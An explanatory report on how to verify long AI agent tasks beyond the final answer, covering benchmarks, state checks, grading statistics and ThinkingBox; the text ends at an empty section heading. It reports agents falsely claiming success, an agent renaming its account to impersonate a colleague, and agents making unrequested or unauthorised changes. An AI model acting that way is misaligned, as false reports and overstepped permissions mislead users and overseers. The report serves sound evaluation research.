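# What a verifier must check beyond the final answer in long agent tasks

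## How long agent tasks work and how they are usually graded

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out with a tool, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. The tool may be a web browser, a command line, a mail account or a company's booking system. People now give agents jobs that would take an employee hours, from repairing a code base to filing an expense claim, and a single job can require hundreds of actions.

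A *verifier*, or *grader*, is the program, model or person that judges whether the agent did the job. Developers use its verdicts to compare models and to train them. Most verifiers check only the final result. This misses little when a task takes three actions, but in a task that takes three hundred, the agent has to remember facts from early on, give up conclusions that turn out to be wrong and fix any work that relied on them. The final result may show very little of this.

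### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model receives at each turn: the user's request, a description of the available tools, and as much of the earlier exchange as fits. The model writes an action, such as a search query or a click at certain coordinates. The harness executes it and adds the result, called an observation, to the text for the next turn. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is finished or reaches its step limit.

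A *run*, or *trajectory*, is the full ordered record of one attempt. In its barest form it is the sequence

(s0, a1, s1, a2, s2, ..., aT, sT)

where s0 is the state of the environment before the agent has done anything, a1 is its first action, s1 is the state after that action, and T is the number of actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a fuller version, with an observation after every action. The addition matters because an observation usually shows only part of the state: one screen of a long spreadsheet, say, or the first ten messages in an inbox.

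Newcomers often confuse the environment state, what the agent currently holds, and what it reports. The environment state is the condition, at a given step, of the files, databases and accounts the agent acts on. The agent holds its context, which is the text the model can read at the current turn, and any notes it has saved to a memory file. The report is its closing message to the user. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives a simple example of how the report and the environment state can differ. An agent may end by telling the user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

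The page, the agent's context and the agent's final report can conflict even in ordinary work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents saw only as screenshots. The best models scored 98%. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the page, which left a value in their context that differed from the one on the page, and they usually reported the work as done without mentioning a problem.

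Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent's context indicated that Alex had received the question and not yet answered, but in the environment the message was in another person's inbox.

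### An invented example

In an invented example, the meeting run, a user asks an agent to arrange a two-day meeting for 40 people on a budget of $30,000. Under company rules, any payment over $5,000 needs the finance department's approval first. At step 5 the user adds that two of the guests use wheelchairs. At step 20 the agent picks Venue A after reading on the venue's website that the hall holds 50. At step 60 the venue writes to say that the hall now holds 35.

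Several other parts of the task depend on the venue. The catering order needs a delivery address, the invitation lists the location, and the budget sheet includes the price of the hall. A *dependency* is the relation between a document or conclusion and the facts it relies on. At the end of the run, the agent tells the user, "Everything is booked for $28,400."

By then the environment state, sT, includes the bookings, the payments and the venue's message from step 60. The agent's context may contain the figure 50, the figure 35, both, or neither, because the harness may have dropped older text to make room. The agent's report contains a price and the word "everything".

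### How long the tasks have become

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) illustrates how long agent tasks can be. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with roughly two minutes in the first OSWorld. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the older benchmark. The count depends heavily on the model and set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed about 150 calls, while Opus 4.7 made nearly 600 when it could send several at once.

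In one task, the agent must file a travel reimbursement. It has to read the company's guideline, pull amounts from messy receipts, match them against mail and bank records, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Ten of the 108 tasks change midway like this, so an agent that treats its first reading as final will get them wrong.

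*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 32 scenarios, each with one to five tasks, where the result of one task affects the next. In one scenario, the agent writes the board game Gomoku and then adds features to it, task by task. On average, a scenario takes 90 tool calls, a million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) and hours of running time.

AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues report in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that METR's figure rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. Anthropic says on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that the model can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days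 and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

Raw length is a poor measure of difficulty, though. In the run with the renamed account, only two of the 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues separate the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, since an agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn twenty necessary operations into eighty. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on retaining state, keeping dependencies in order or recovering from problems across many interactions. This report uses *horizon* in a related sense, to mean the number of steps that depend on one another. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another computer-use benchmark, gives this number explicitly, with an average of 9.2 subgoals per task that the agent has to reach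 in sequence.

### The usual graders

The simplest grader, *exact match*, checks whether the agent's answer is identical to the one in an answer key. It suits questions with one right answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, but it can reject correct answers that are written differently. If the key gives the meeting run's total cost as "$28,400", an agent that writes "28.4 thousand dollars" fails. Developers therefore often accept variants or have a model compare the answers. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) uses a small Gemini model to check each answer against a reference on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research agents.

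The usual grader for code is a set of *unit tests*, short programs that run part of the software and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from Python projects. An agent passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. Tests can depend on details the agent was never given. Anthropic warns that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, require a script without specifying a file path, but the tests check only one path, so a working script saved elsewhere fails.

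A *comparison of the final state* applies the same idea to databases, documents and accounts. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization* grades WorkBench, a set of office tasks, by replaying the agent's actions and comparing the resulting state with the expected one, which gives a pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* breaks the expected state into checkpoints, about 27 per task. A checkpoint can still leave out part of the request. In XLANG Lab's example, a user wants the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the waypoints, so a driving route through the same places would get credit.

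Tasks with checkpoints can be scored in two ways. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, the binary score counts only tasks on which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints met. If 27 checkpoints carry equal weight, an agent that meets 26 of them gets a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero. The binary score is more useful to someone who needs a task finished, such as an expense claim. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 54.8% on the partial score and 20.6% on the binary one. Partial scores have climbed fast since then, and Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at 89.3% on the offline part of a later release, OSWorld 2.1. Binary scores have also risen, from a much lower base. Steel.dev, a company that collects published results, lists Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% binary on a version of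 OSWorld 2.0 with modified tasks and grading.

When a task has no single correct end state, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a grader scores separately. For the meeting run, the criteria might be that the hall seats 40, that wheelchair users can reach it, and that the total stays under $30,000. In *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization*'s implementation of the Finance-Agent benchmark, the score is the fraction of items passed. Some items describe a contradiction with the reference material, and the agent passes them when the grader finds no such contradiction. Vague criteria produce unstable scores. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it.

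An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades the agent's work, often using a rubric. It can assess qualities that are hard to check with code, such as the tone of an email or the look of a web page, but its verdicts can change between readings, and developers need to calibrate it against people. XLANG Lab limits judges to about 11.5% of the total score and gives them yes-or-no checklists. Li and colleagues rely on them more, with one model reading the code and another viewing screenshots and recordings. They measured a kappa of 0.93 between their judges and human experts on 50 tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

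Whichever grader they use, developers usually run each task several times, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 98%, but the chance that all three succeed is about 42% (0.75³). The chance that all k attempts succeed is called pass^k, and Anthropic recommends this measure where customers expect the agent to work every time.

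### Outcome and process grading

*Outcome grading* scores only the final answer or the final environment state. *Process grading* also scores what happened during the run. The distinction is familiar from research on training models in mathematics, where a grader may check the answer or each line of the working. In the notation above, an outcome grader needs sT or the agent's answer, while a process grader can use every state and action since s0.

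Wang and colleagues define the difference formally. A task has a condition G that should hold at the end, a set of authorised actions, and some invariants, which are conditions the agent must not break along the way. *Task completion* requires only that G holds in the final state. *Policy-compliant completion* also requires that every action was authorised and that the invariants held wherever they applied. In the meeting run, G includes having a suitable hall within budget. The rule that finance must approve the payment before it is made constrains the order of the actions.

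The number of checks doesn't determine the kind of grading. OSWorld 2.0's 27 checkpoints all examine the final state, so they are a finer-grained form of outcome grading. XLANG Lab chose outcome grading to leave agents free to solve a task in different ways. The checkpoints also allow partial credit, which is useful because a failed final state may still contain completed sub-tasks, as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points out. *OSWorld-Pro* instead tracks subgoals throughout the run, which reveals behaviour that a check of the final state would miss. For example, Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but still spent more than 50 steps on actions that served none of them.

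Developers often use both kinds of grading. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioner's guide, recommends first treating the agent as a black box and checking only whether it met the user's goal. Once developers know which jobs fail most, they check the individual steps for whether the agent chose the right tool, gave it complete inputs and handled empty results. Anthropic's sample grader for a customer refund uses both kinds from the start. It checks the database to confirm that the refund went through, and the record of the run to confirm that the agent called the identity verification tool.

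*AGIBenchmark* (2026) scores the goal, the process and the evidence separately instead of adding them up. The evidence score measures whether the agent's own observations supported its result. Where all three scores apply, a run falls into one of four groups: full success, goal reached with a breach of process, goal reached properly but on insufficient evidence, and goal not reached. An outcome grader that checks only the goal would pass the first three groups without distinguishing them.

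## Why a correct ending proves less as a task gets longer

An outcome grader computes its score from sT, the last state of the environment, so two runs that end in the same state get the same score, whatever the agent did on the way there. This is true of a unit test, OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints, and an expert who inspects only the finished files. Adding more checks on the last state wouldn't distinguish the runs, because both would get the same result on every check.

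### Two runs with the same last state

Suppose the agent in the meeting run finds a suitable hall for $12,000, above the $5,000 limit. In one run, finance approves the payment at step 80 and the agent pays at step 85. In another, the agent pays at step 80 and gets approval at step 85. Both runs end with a booked hall, a $12,000 payment and an approval on file. Only the first run complies with company rules, but a grader that compares the final state with the expected one passes both.

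A check of the final state can also miss violations of rules that forbid an action outright. An agent told never to delete the guest list might delete it at step 120, notice the mistake and restore an identical copy at step 130. The final files would look the same as if the agent had never touched the list, but anyone who opened the folder at step 125 would have found the list missing.

One common exception is a system that stores the order of events in its state. If the payment record and the approval both carry a time, the two runs end in different states, and a grader can compare the times. This works only for events that the system logs, and only if the agent can't edit the log.

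Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to prove programs correct. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treated an execution as an infinite sequence of states and defined a *property* as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. They represented an execution that stops by repeating its final state forever. A condition on the final state is therefore a property, but so is "approval came before payment", which depends on states in the middle of the run.

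Alpern and Schneider distinguished two classes of property. A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point in the execution, and nothing afterward can undo it. One of their examples is first-come-first-served, which is violated when a request is served ahead of an earlier one. Similarly, an agent violates a safety property if it pays without the required prior approval. A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as the agent booking a hall. No unfinished execution can violate it, because the good thing may still happen. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on a run combines something the agent must never do with something it must eventually do.

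A verifier that reads the run as it happens can identify the step at which the agent paid too early, and could even block the payment. But it can't conclude that the agent failed to book a hall until the agent stops or reaches its step limit.

The division between safety and liveness differs from the one between process and outcome grading, though. "If the agent stops, the hall it has booked seats 40" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but a grader can check it from the final state alone. Outcome grading fails when a property depends on information about earlier states that the final state doesn't preserve.

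### What a pass means after 10 steps and after 100

How often a correct ending comes from a bad run depends partly on the length of the task. A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of the scale. Call a step *sound* if the agent followed the rules and relied on facts that were true at the time, and call a run sound if all its steps were. Suppose each step has an independent 0.99 probability of being sound, so a run of n steps is sound with probability 0.99^n. Suppose also that the grader passes 95% of sound runs and 30% of unsound ones. Some of the unsound runs that pass are *corrupt successes*, in which the agent reached the right end state but broke a rule or misinformed the user. In others, a mistake made no difference to the result.

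Out of 1,000 runs of 100 steps, about 366 are sound, and 348 of those pass. Of the 634 unsound runs, 190 pass. A run that passes is therefore sound in 348 cases out of 538, or 65% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the general formula is

P(sound | pass) = 0.95 × 0.99^n / (0.95 × 0.99^n + 0.30 × (1 − 0.99^n))

| Steps | Runs that are sound | Runs that pass | Passing runs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
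| 10 | 90% | 89% | 97% |
| 30 | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 54% | 65% |
| 300 | 5% | 33% | 14% |

The grader is as accurate at 100 steps as at 10, so a pass multiplies the odds that the run was sound by the same factor, 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. But the odds before grading are about 9.5 to 1 at 10 steps and only 0.58 to 1 at 100, so they are still much lower at 100 steps after a pass.

A stricter grader would help a good deal. If it passed only 5% of unsound runs, 92% of the 100-step runs it passed would be sound. A better agent also helps, but less as tasks get longer. If each step were sound 99.9% of the time, 97% of the 100-step runs that passed the original grader would be sound, but at 1,000 steps the share would be back to 65%. People give better agents longer tasks, so some of the gain is lost in practice.

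The calculation treats every error as permanent, but real agents often notice and fix their mistakes. If the agent repairs 80% of its unsound steps before they affect anything else, the effective rate of sound steps rises from 0.99 to 0.998, and the 65% becomes 93%. The agent can repair a wrong figure in the budget sheet but not the early payment, because approval at step 85 doesn't undo paying without it at step 80.

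Experiments from 2025 and 2026 contradict the assumptions of independence and a constant 0.99. Independence means that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, and a constant 0.99 means that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one.

### How errors build up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same model. If a language model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Its success rate therefore falls to 50% after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. A small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks at the same success rate. For example, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the 50% point from about 69 steps to about 693.

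They then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But Qwen3-32B, the best model that answered without written reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

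To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history that the models could read, inserting wrong totals at a chosen rate. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled a long but correct history better, but they still did worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

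Leading agents now run on reasoning models, so this form of error accumulation may matter less than it did in 2025. But agents also leave mistakes in files and databases, and later work builds on them. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *SWE-Milestone*. They reconstructed the history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality, and mapped the dependencies between them. They then compared how agents did when they started each milestone from the correct code with how they did when they had to continue from their own earlier work.

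Agents that started from correct code scored over 80%. When they had to build on their own code, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%. The gap was widest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher in both conditions. The comparison between conditions is more durable than the scores, because the milestones were the same and the agents could evidently complete them when they started from correct code.

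Deng and colleagues also found that agents kept delivering new features at a nearly steady rate but kept breaking existing ones. The researchers tracked each test that started to fail through the later milestones until the agent fixed the failure or the run ended. Opus 4.6 fixed some of these failures, but late in the projects, a growing share of its failures came from earlier milestones. The milestones that agents completed in full were mostly early ones with few prerequisites.

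Besides letting mistakes carry forward, a longer task can make the individual steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each 24-step chain was exactly the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Mistakes in steps 25 to 48 can't have affected the earlier steps, so the same steps must have been harder inside the longer task.

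In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little came from the request for more steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop on the first 48 steps, 31.5 percentage points, when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. Both are small models doing arithmetic, so leading agents doing office work may not show a drop of the same size. If they showed even a slight drop, the invented calculation would be too optimistic. For example, if the probability of a sound step fell from 0.99 to 0.985 in a 100-step task, 47% of passing runs would be sound instead of 65%.

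The closest evidence for everyday work comes from *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), a benchmark released in December 2026. It has 32 projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds, and runs them in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services that keep their state between actions. A project can take thousands of steps, and its later stages depend on the agent's earlier decisions, calculations and files. State checkers and rubric-based verifiers grade the subtasks, using an average of 195 criteria per project.

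The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project. Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks on their own, and the agents did substantially better than when the same subtasks came up inside a complete project. The scoring criteria were identical, so stricter grading can't explain the difference. Inherited mistakes and the length of the context could both contribute, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

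HandsOffBench's verifiers check the final environment state and the files the agent produced. The 38.5% therefore counts any subtask that ended correctly, even if the agent broke a rule along the way.

### Failed runs that were mostly sound

If HandsOffBench had given each project only a pass or fail, every agent would have scored zero, and the improvement from 31.5% to 38.5% of subtasks would not have shown. A binary score hides partial progress like this whenever a task is long and must be fully completed to pass. In the meeting run, an agent that arranges everything but puts the wrong date on the invitation at step 298 gets the same zero as an agent that gives up at step 10. In the invented calculation, the failed 100-step runs average more than 98 sound steps.

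*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) shows how much higher strong agents can score when test plans are counted individually than when whole products are counted. Replit, whose platform lets people build software by asking an agent, uses this benchmark to choose its models. The agents build 17 web products over 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then tests the finished products in a browser using 544 test plans, and a build passes only if it passes every plan for that product. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds fully work.

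Multiplication accounts for much of this gap. Products have 32 plans on average, and if each plan passed independently 98% of the time, all 32 would pass about 52% of the time. The best measured result is higher, which suggests that failures tend to cluster in the same builds. The strict score is also rising quickly. Across three releases of one model family, the share of public products that worked in full on a single attempt went from 3% to 53%.

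The strict score is of limited use to a developer who wants to improve the agent, because it doesn't show where the run went wrong. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one faulty step among 300 takes more than eight bits.

Several benchmarks therefore grade the parts of a task separately. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) divides each command-line task into a few meaningful subtasks with their own checks, whereas the original Terminal-Bench recorded only whether the agent solved the task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* notes that such scores distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that made little progress, and help show whether the agent struggled with planning, implementation or using feedback.

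Even with subtask scores, a verifier can look for the error in the wrong place. Suppose the agent in the meeting run switches to another hall but leaves the old address on the catering order. The catering subtask fails, although the agent ordered the right food for the right number of people. The error came later, when the agent changed the venue without updating the order.

### What repeated runs can and can't show

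A pass may also be luck, and the obvious remedy is to run the task again. To estimate pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, a developer runs the task n times, counts the c runs that passed, and computes

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the recorded ones all passed. With 6 passes in 8 runs, the estimate for k = 3 is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the pass rate of 6/8 would give 42%, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful run to count more than once. For a whole benchmark, the developer averages the estimates over the tasks.

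Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, presents Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which grades agents on the records they leave in a company's systems and tests whether they can succeed 20 times in a row. An agent that passes 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing so.

Running each task more than once separates luck on a given task from differences between tasks. Suppose two agents each pass half of their runs. The first passes every task half the time, so its pass^2 is 25%. The second always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, so its pass^2 is 50%. A user could rely on the second agent for the tasks it can do, but couldn't rely on the first for any task. Real agents seem closer to the second kind than they would be if their attempts at a task were independent. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) of METR's repeated runs, in which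 all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Repeating a task can't expose a fault that the grader misses every time. An agent that always pays first and asks for approval afterwards will pass 20 times out of 20 if the grader checks only that the payment and the approval exist. Several passes don't make up for a lenient grader when the faults are random, either. With the invented numbers for 100 steps, if three independent runs all pass, there is only a 27% chance that all three are sound.

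Results recorded at the end of each run also don't show when in the run failure is most likely. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. In 2026 Ord revised this view and concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

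Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion by itself, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, and agents get through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.4. Average success is then 65% for one-hour tasks, 48.5% for two-hour tasks and about 40% for three-hour tasks. Agents seem to grow more reliable as they work, with survival rates of 65% in the first hour, 75% in the second and 82% in the third, even though the hourly risk within each task is constant.

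Repeated runs can help here, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes attempts at the same task agree more often. But inferring the risk within a run from that agreement requires assuming that the early steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short one. This assumption failed for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b in the arithmetic experiments. Zhao proves that final results usually can't reveal the failure, because if success falls steadily with length, a statistical model in which early steps are equally hard at every length fits the same results exactly. To test the assumption, a developer has to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint before the end.

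## Checking the records an agent leaves and the states it passed through

A *state check* grades an agent on the records in its environment, regardless of what the agent reports. It usually compares the final state, but it can also examine intermediate states.

### A state check step by step

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. Before the run, the harness loads a fixed set of records, including an open support ticket and a booking with an empty list of special requests. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of these records, so earlier attempts can't affect the result.

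The agent then talks to a simulated user, another language model that gives the booking reference only when asked. The agent can change records only through its task tools, so any difference in the records at the end comes from this run.

When the conversation ends, the harness retrieves the final records through a channel the agent can't use and compares them with the expected ones. The booking should list the request, and the ticket should have the status "solved". An agent that confirms the request but leaves it off the booking fails. To compare whole databases quickly, the harness computes a *hash* of each, a short code that changes if any of the contents change. The database doesn't record whether the agent told the traveller that the quiet room depends on availability, so a language model checks that.

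The last step is to look for changes nobody asked for. Comparing hashes of the whole database detects these automatically but doesn't show what changed, which a *diff*, or list of differences, does. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies every table before and after the run and sorts the differences into rows that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task comes with assertions about the diff, for example that it contains exactly one new calendar event with a certain title. Under a *closed-world* rule, the run fails if any change neither matches an assertion nor is limited to fields that the task marks as ignored, such as the time of the last update.

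In the meeting run, the expected diff would include a new booking, a payment and a catering order. Suppose the agent also cancelled another team's reservation to free up the hall. A grader that checked only for the required records would still pass the run. A grader with a closed-world rule would fail it because the cancellation isn't in the expected diff.

The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check only that the requested state exists, so an agent that also creates a duplicate record passes. The researchers therefore reviewed the agents' requests separately. On 12 tasks in ServiceNow, an IT support platform, one agent's most frequent write operation was creating a script that could run arbitrary code on the server.

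The comparison must also check how the system stores each value. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a run where everything the user could see was correct but one stored field had the wrong type, as when a program saves the text "35" instead of the number 35. The agent reported success, and only a check that distinguished types caught the error.

### τ-bench, AppWorld and their successors

Two benchmarks from 2024 established this way of grading. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. An agent scores 1 if the final database matches the one that the annotated correct actions would produce and its replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. This works only if each task has a single possible outcome, so Yao and colleagues designed the tasks that way. They also acknowledged that a passing score might not be sufficient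 evidence of success.

τ-bench's grader hashes the environment's database, so an extra change to any record in it would fail the run, although the grader can't identify the change. This contradicts Pysklo and colleagues' claim that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses changes to unrelated records.

AppWorld, by Trivedi and colleagues, gives agents 750 tasks and nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), the grader checks the final database against several hand-written assertions. Some test for *collateral damage*, meaning changes the task didn't call for. An agent that pays back the right friend but also empties the user's shopping cart would fail such a test. Because the assertions describe conditions instead of a complete database, they can accept more than one solution.

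Later versions of τ-bench extended the grading. *τ²-Bench* (2025) separately checks the database, what the agent told the user and which actions it took, and adds a category for criteria written in ordinary language. In 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench, which adds large document collections, voice conversations and corrections to existing tasks.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems in their grading or specification. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others included cancellations that the airline's policy prohibited, so an agent had to break the policy to pass. Princeton now also offers a subset of 26 tasks without these problems.

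A verifier that grades an agent by its final database has to check the database as the agent left it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) found that τ-bench's grader resets the database to work out the expected state and never restores it. The first score is correct because the grader hashes the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's own harness scored each run again after the session had ended, which compared the reference solution with itself. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

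The same grader can also add the reference actions to the record of the run. Chen cites a count of 2,334 airline runs in a public archive, where 65% of the records ended with actions the agent hadn't taken. A verifier that graded the process from these records would credit or blame the agent for actions the grader added. Developers can avoid both problems by saving the final state and the record before grading starts, then working out the expected state in a separate copy.

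### ThinkingBox

The quiet-room task comes from Microsoft's ThinkingBox, the test of repeated success that Kundu presents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method and results. The benchmark has 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The tasks follow the structure of confidential business cases but use invented records. A run passes only if it passes every check, as with OSWorld 2.0's binary score. For every task, the benchmark compares the final database with one expected state. For thirty tasks, a model also judges a specific property of the agent's closing message, such as whether it leaves out confidential information about a hotel.

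They ran 18 models 20 times on each task. The results for four of them show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Trials passed | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 is dependable on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-5.4 can do more tasks at least some of the time. The 18 models don't include newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, whose scores may well be higher.

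In one failed run, the database comparison exposed the agent's false claim of success. A bank employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it and received an error saying that he already had access. The correct procedure was to revoke the old permission, grant the new one and record the change in a ticket. Instead, the agent told him that it had updated his access. The grader found 12 access records instead of the expected 13, and five tickets instead of six.

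A verifier that relied on simpler signs of completion would have missed most failures like this one. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed trials from 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent ended the conversation properly, had called at least one tool that changes records, and got no explicit error from its last tool call. The database comparison showed extra changes in 43% of the failed trials and missing changes in 25%.

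On 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the grader does not check the agent's closing message, so an agent that makes the correct change and then misinforms the user still passes. Li and colleagues accepted this to keep the verdict deterministic.

### When agents wrongly report success

The run with the bank employee is a *false success*, meaning the agent said the task was done when it wasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measures how common this is in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message. In 616 of them, or 36%, the agent claimed to have completed an action. In 753 it either admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. People who read 200 of the labelled runs agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of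 cases.

False successes made up about 6% of all runs. They accounted for nearly half of failed runs on the airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom, where the simulated customer could also check whether the agent's fix had worked. This may explain the difference, but Advani couldn't rule out other causes with only one such domain.

Advani also examined AppWorld, where some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out agent designs that never record a failure, so this figure doesn't give the rate for current agents.

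A company that runs an agent for real customers has no expected database to compare with, so it may ask a language model to judge the conversation instead. Advani tested how well five judge models separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

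The judges seemed to take confident wording as evidence of completion. They consistently rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, although both had failed. For three of the judges, confident claims were associated with completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because when Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results, the best score was only 0.61. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may be better at checking claims against tool results.

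A small classifier did better. It counts the words and word pairs in a run and combines the counts using decision trees that Advani trained on labelled examples. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

This last comparison exaggerates the difference. Based on the published rates, false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could catch at most 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging a tenth of the runs. The classifier also scores higher on AUROC, which is a fairer comparison.

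Half the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review. The classifier also learned vocabulary specific to each business. Training it on airline runs and testing it on retail ones, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC to 0.67. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the environment state.

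### Checking the states in between

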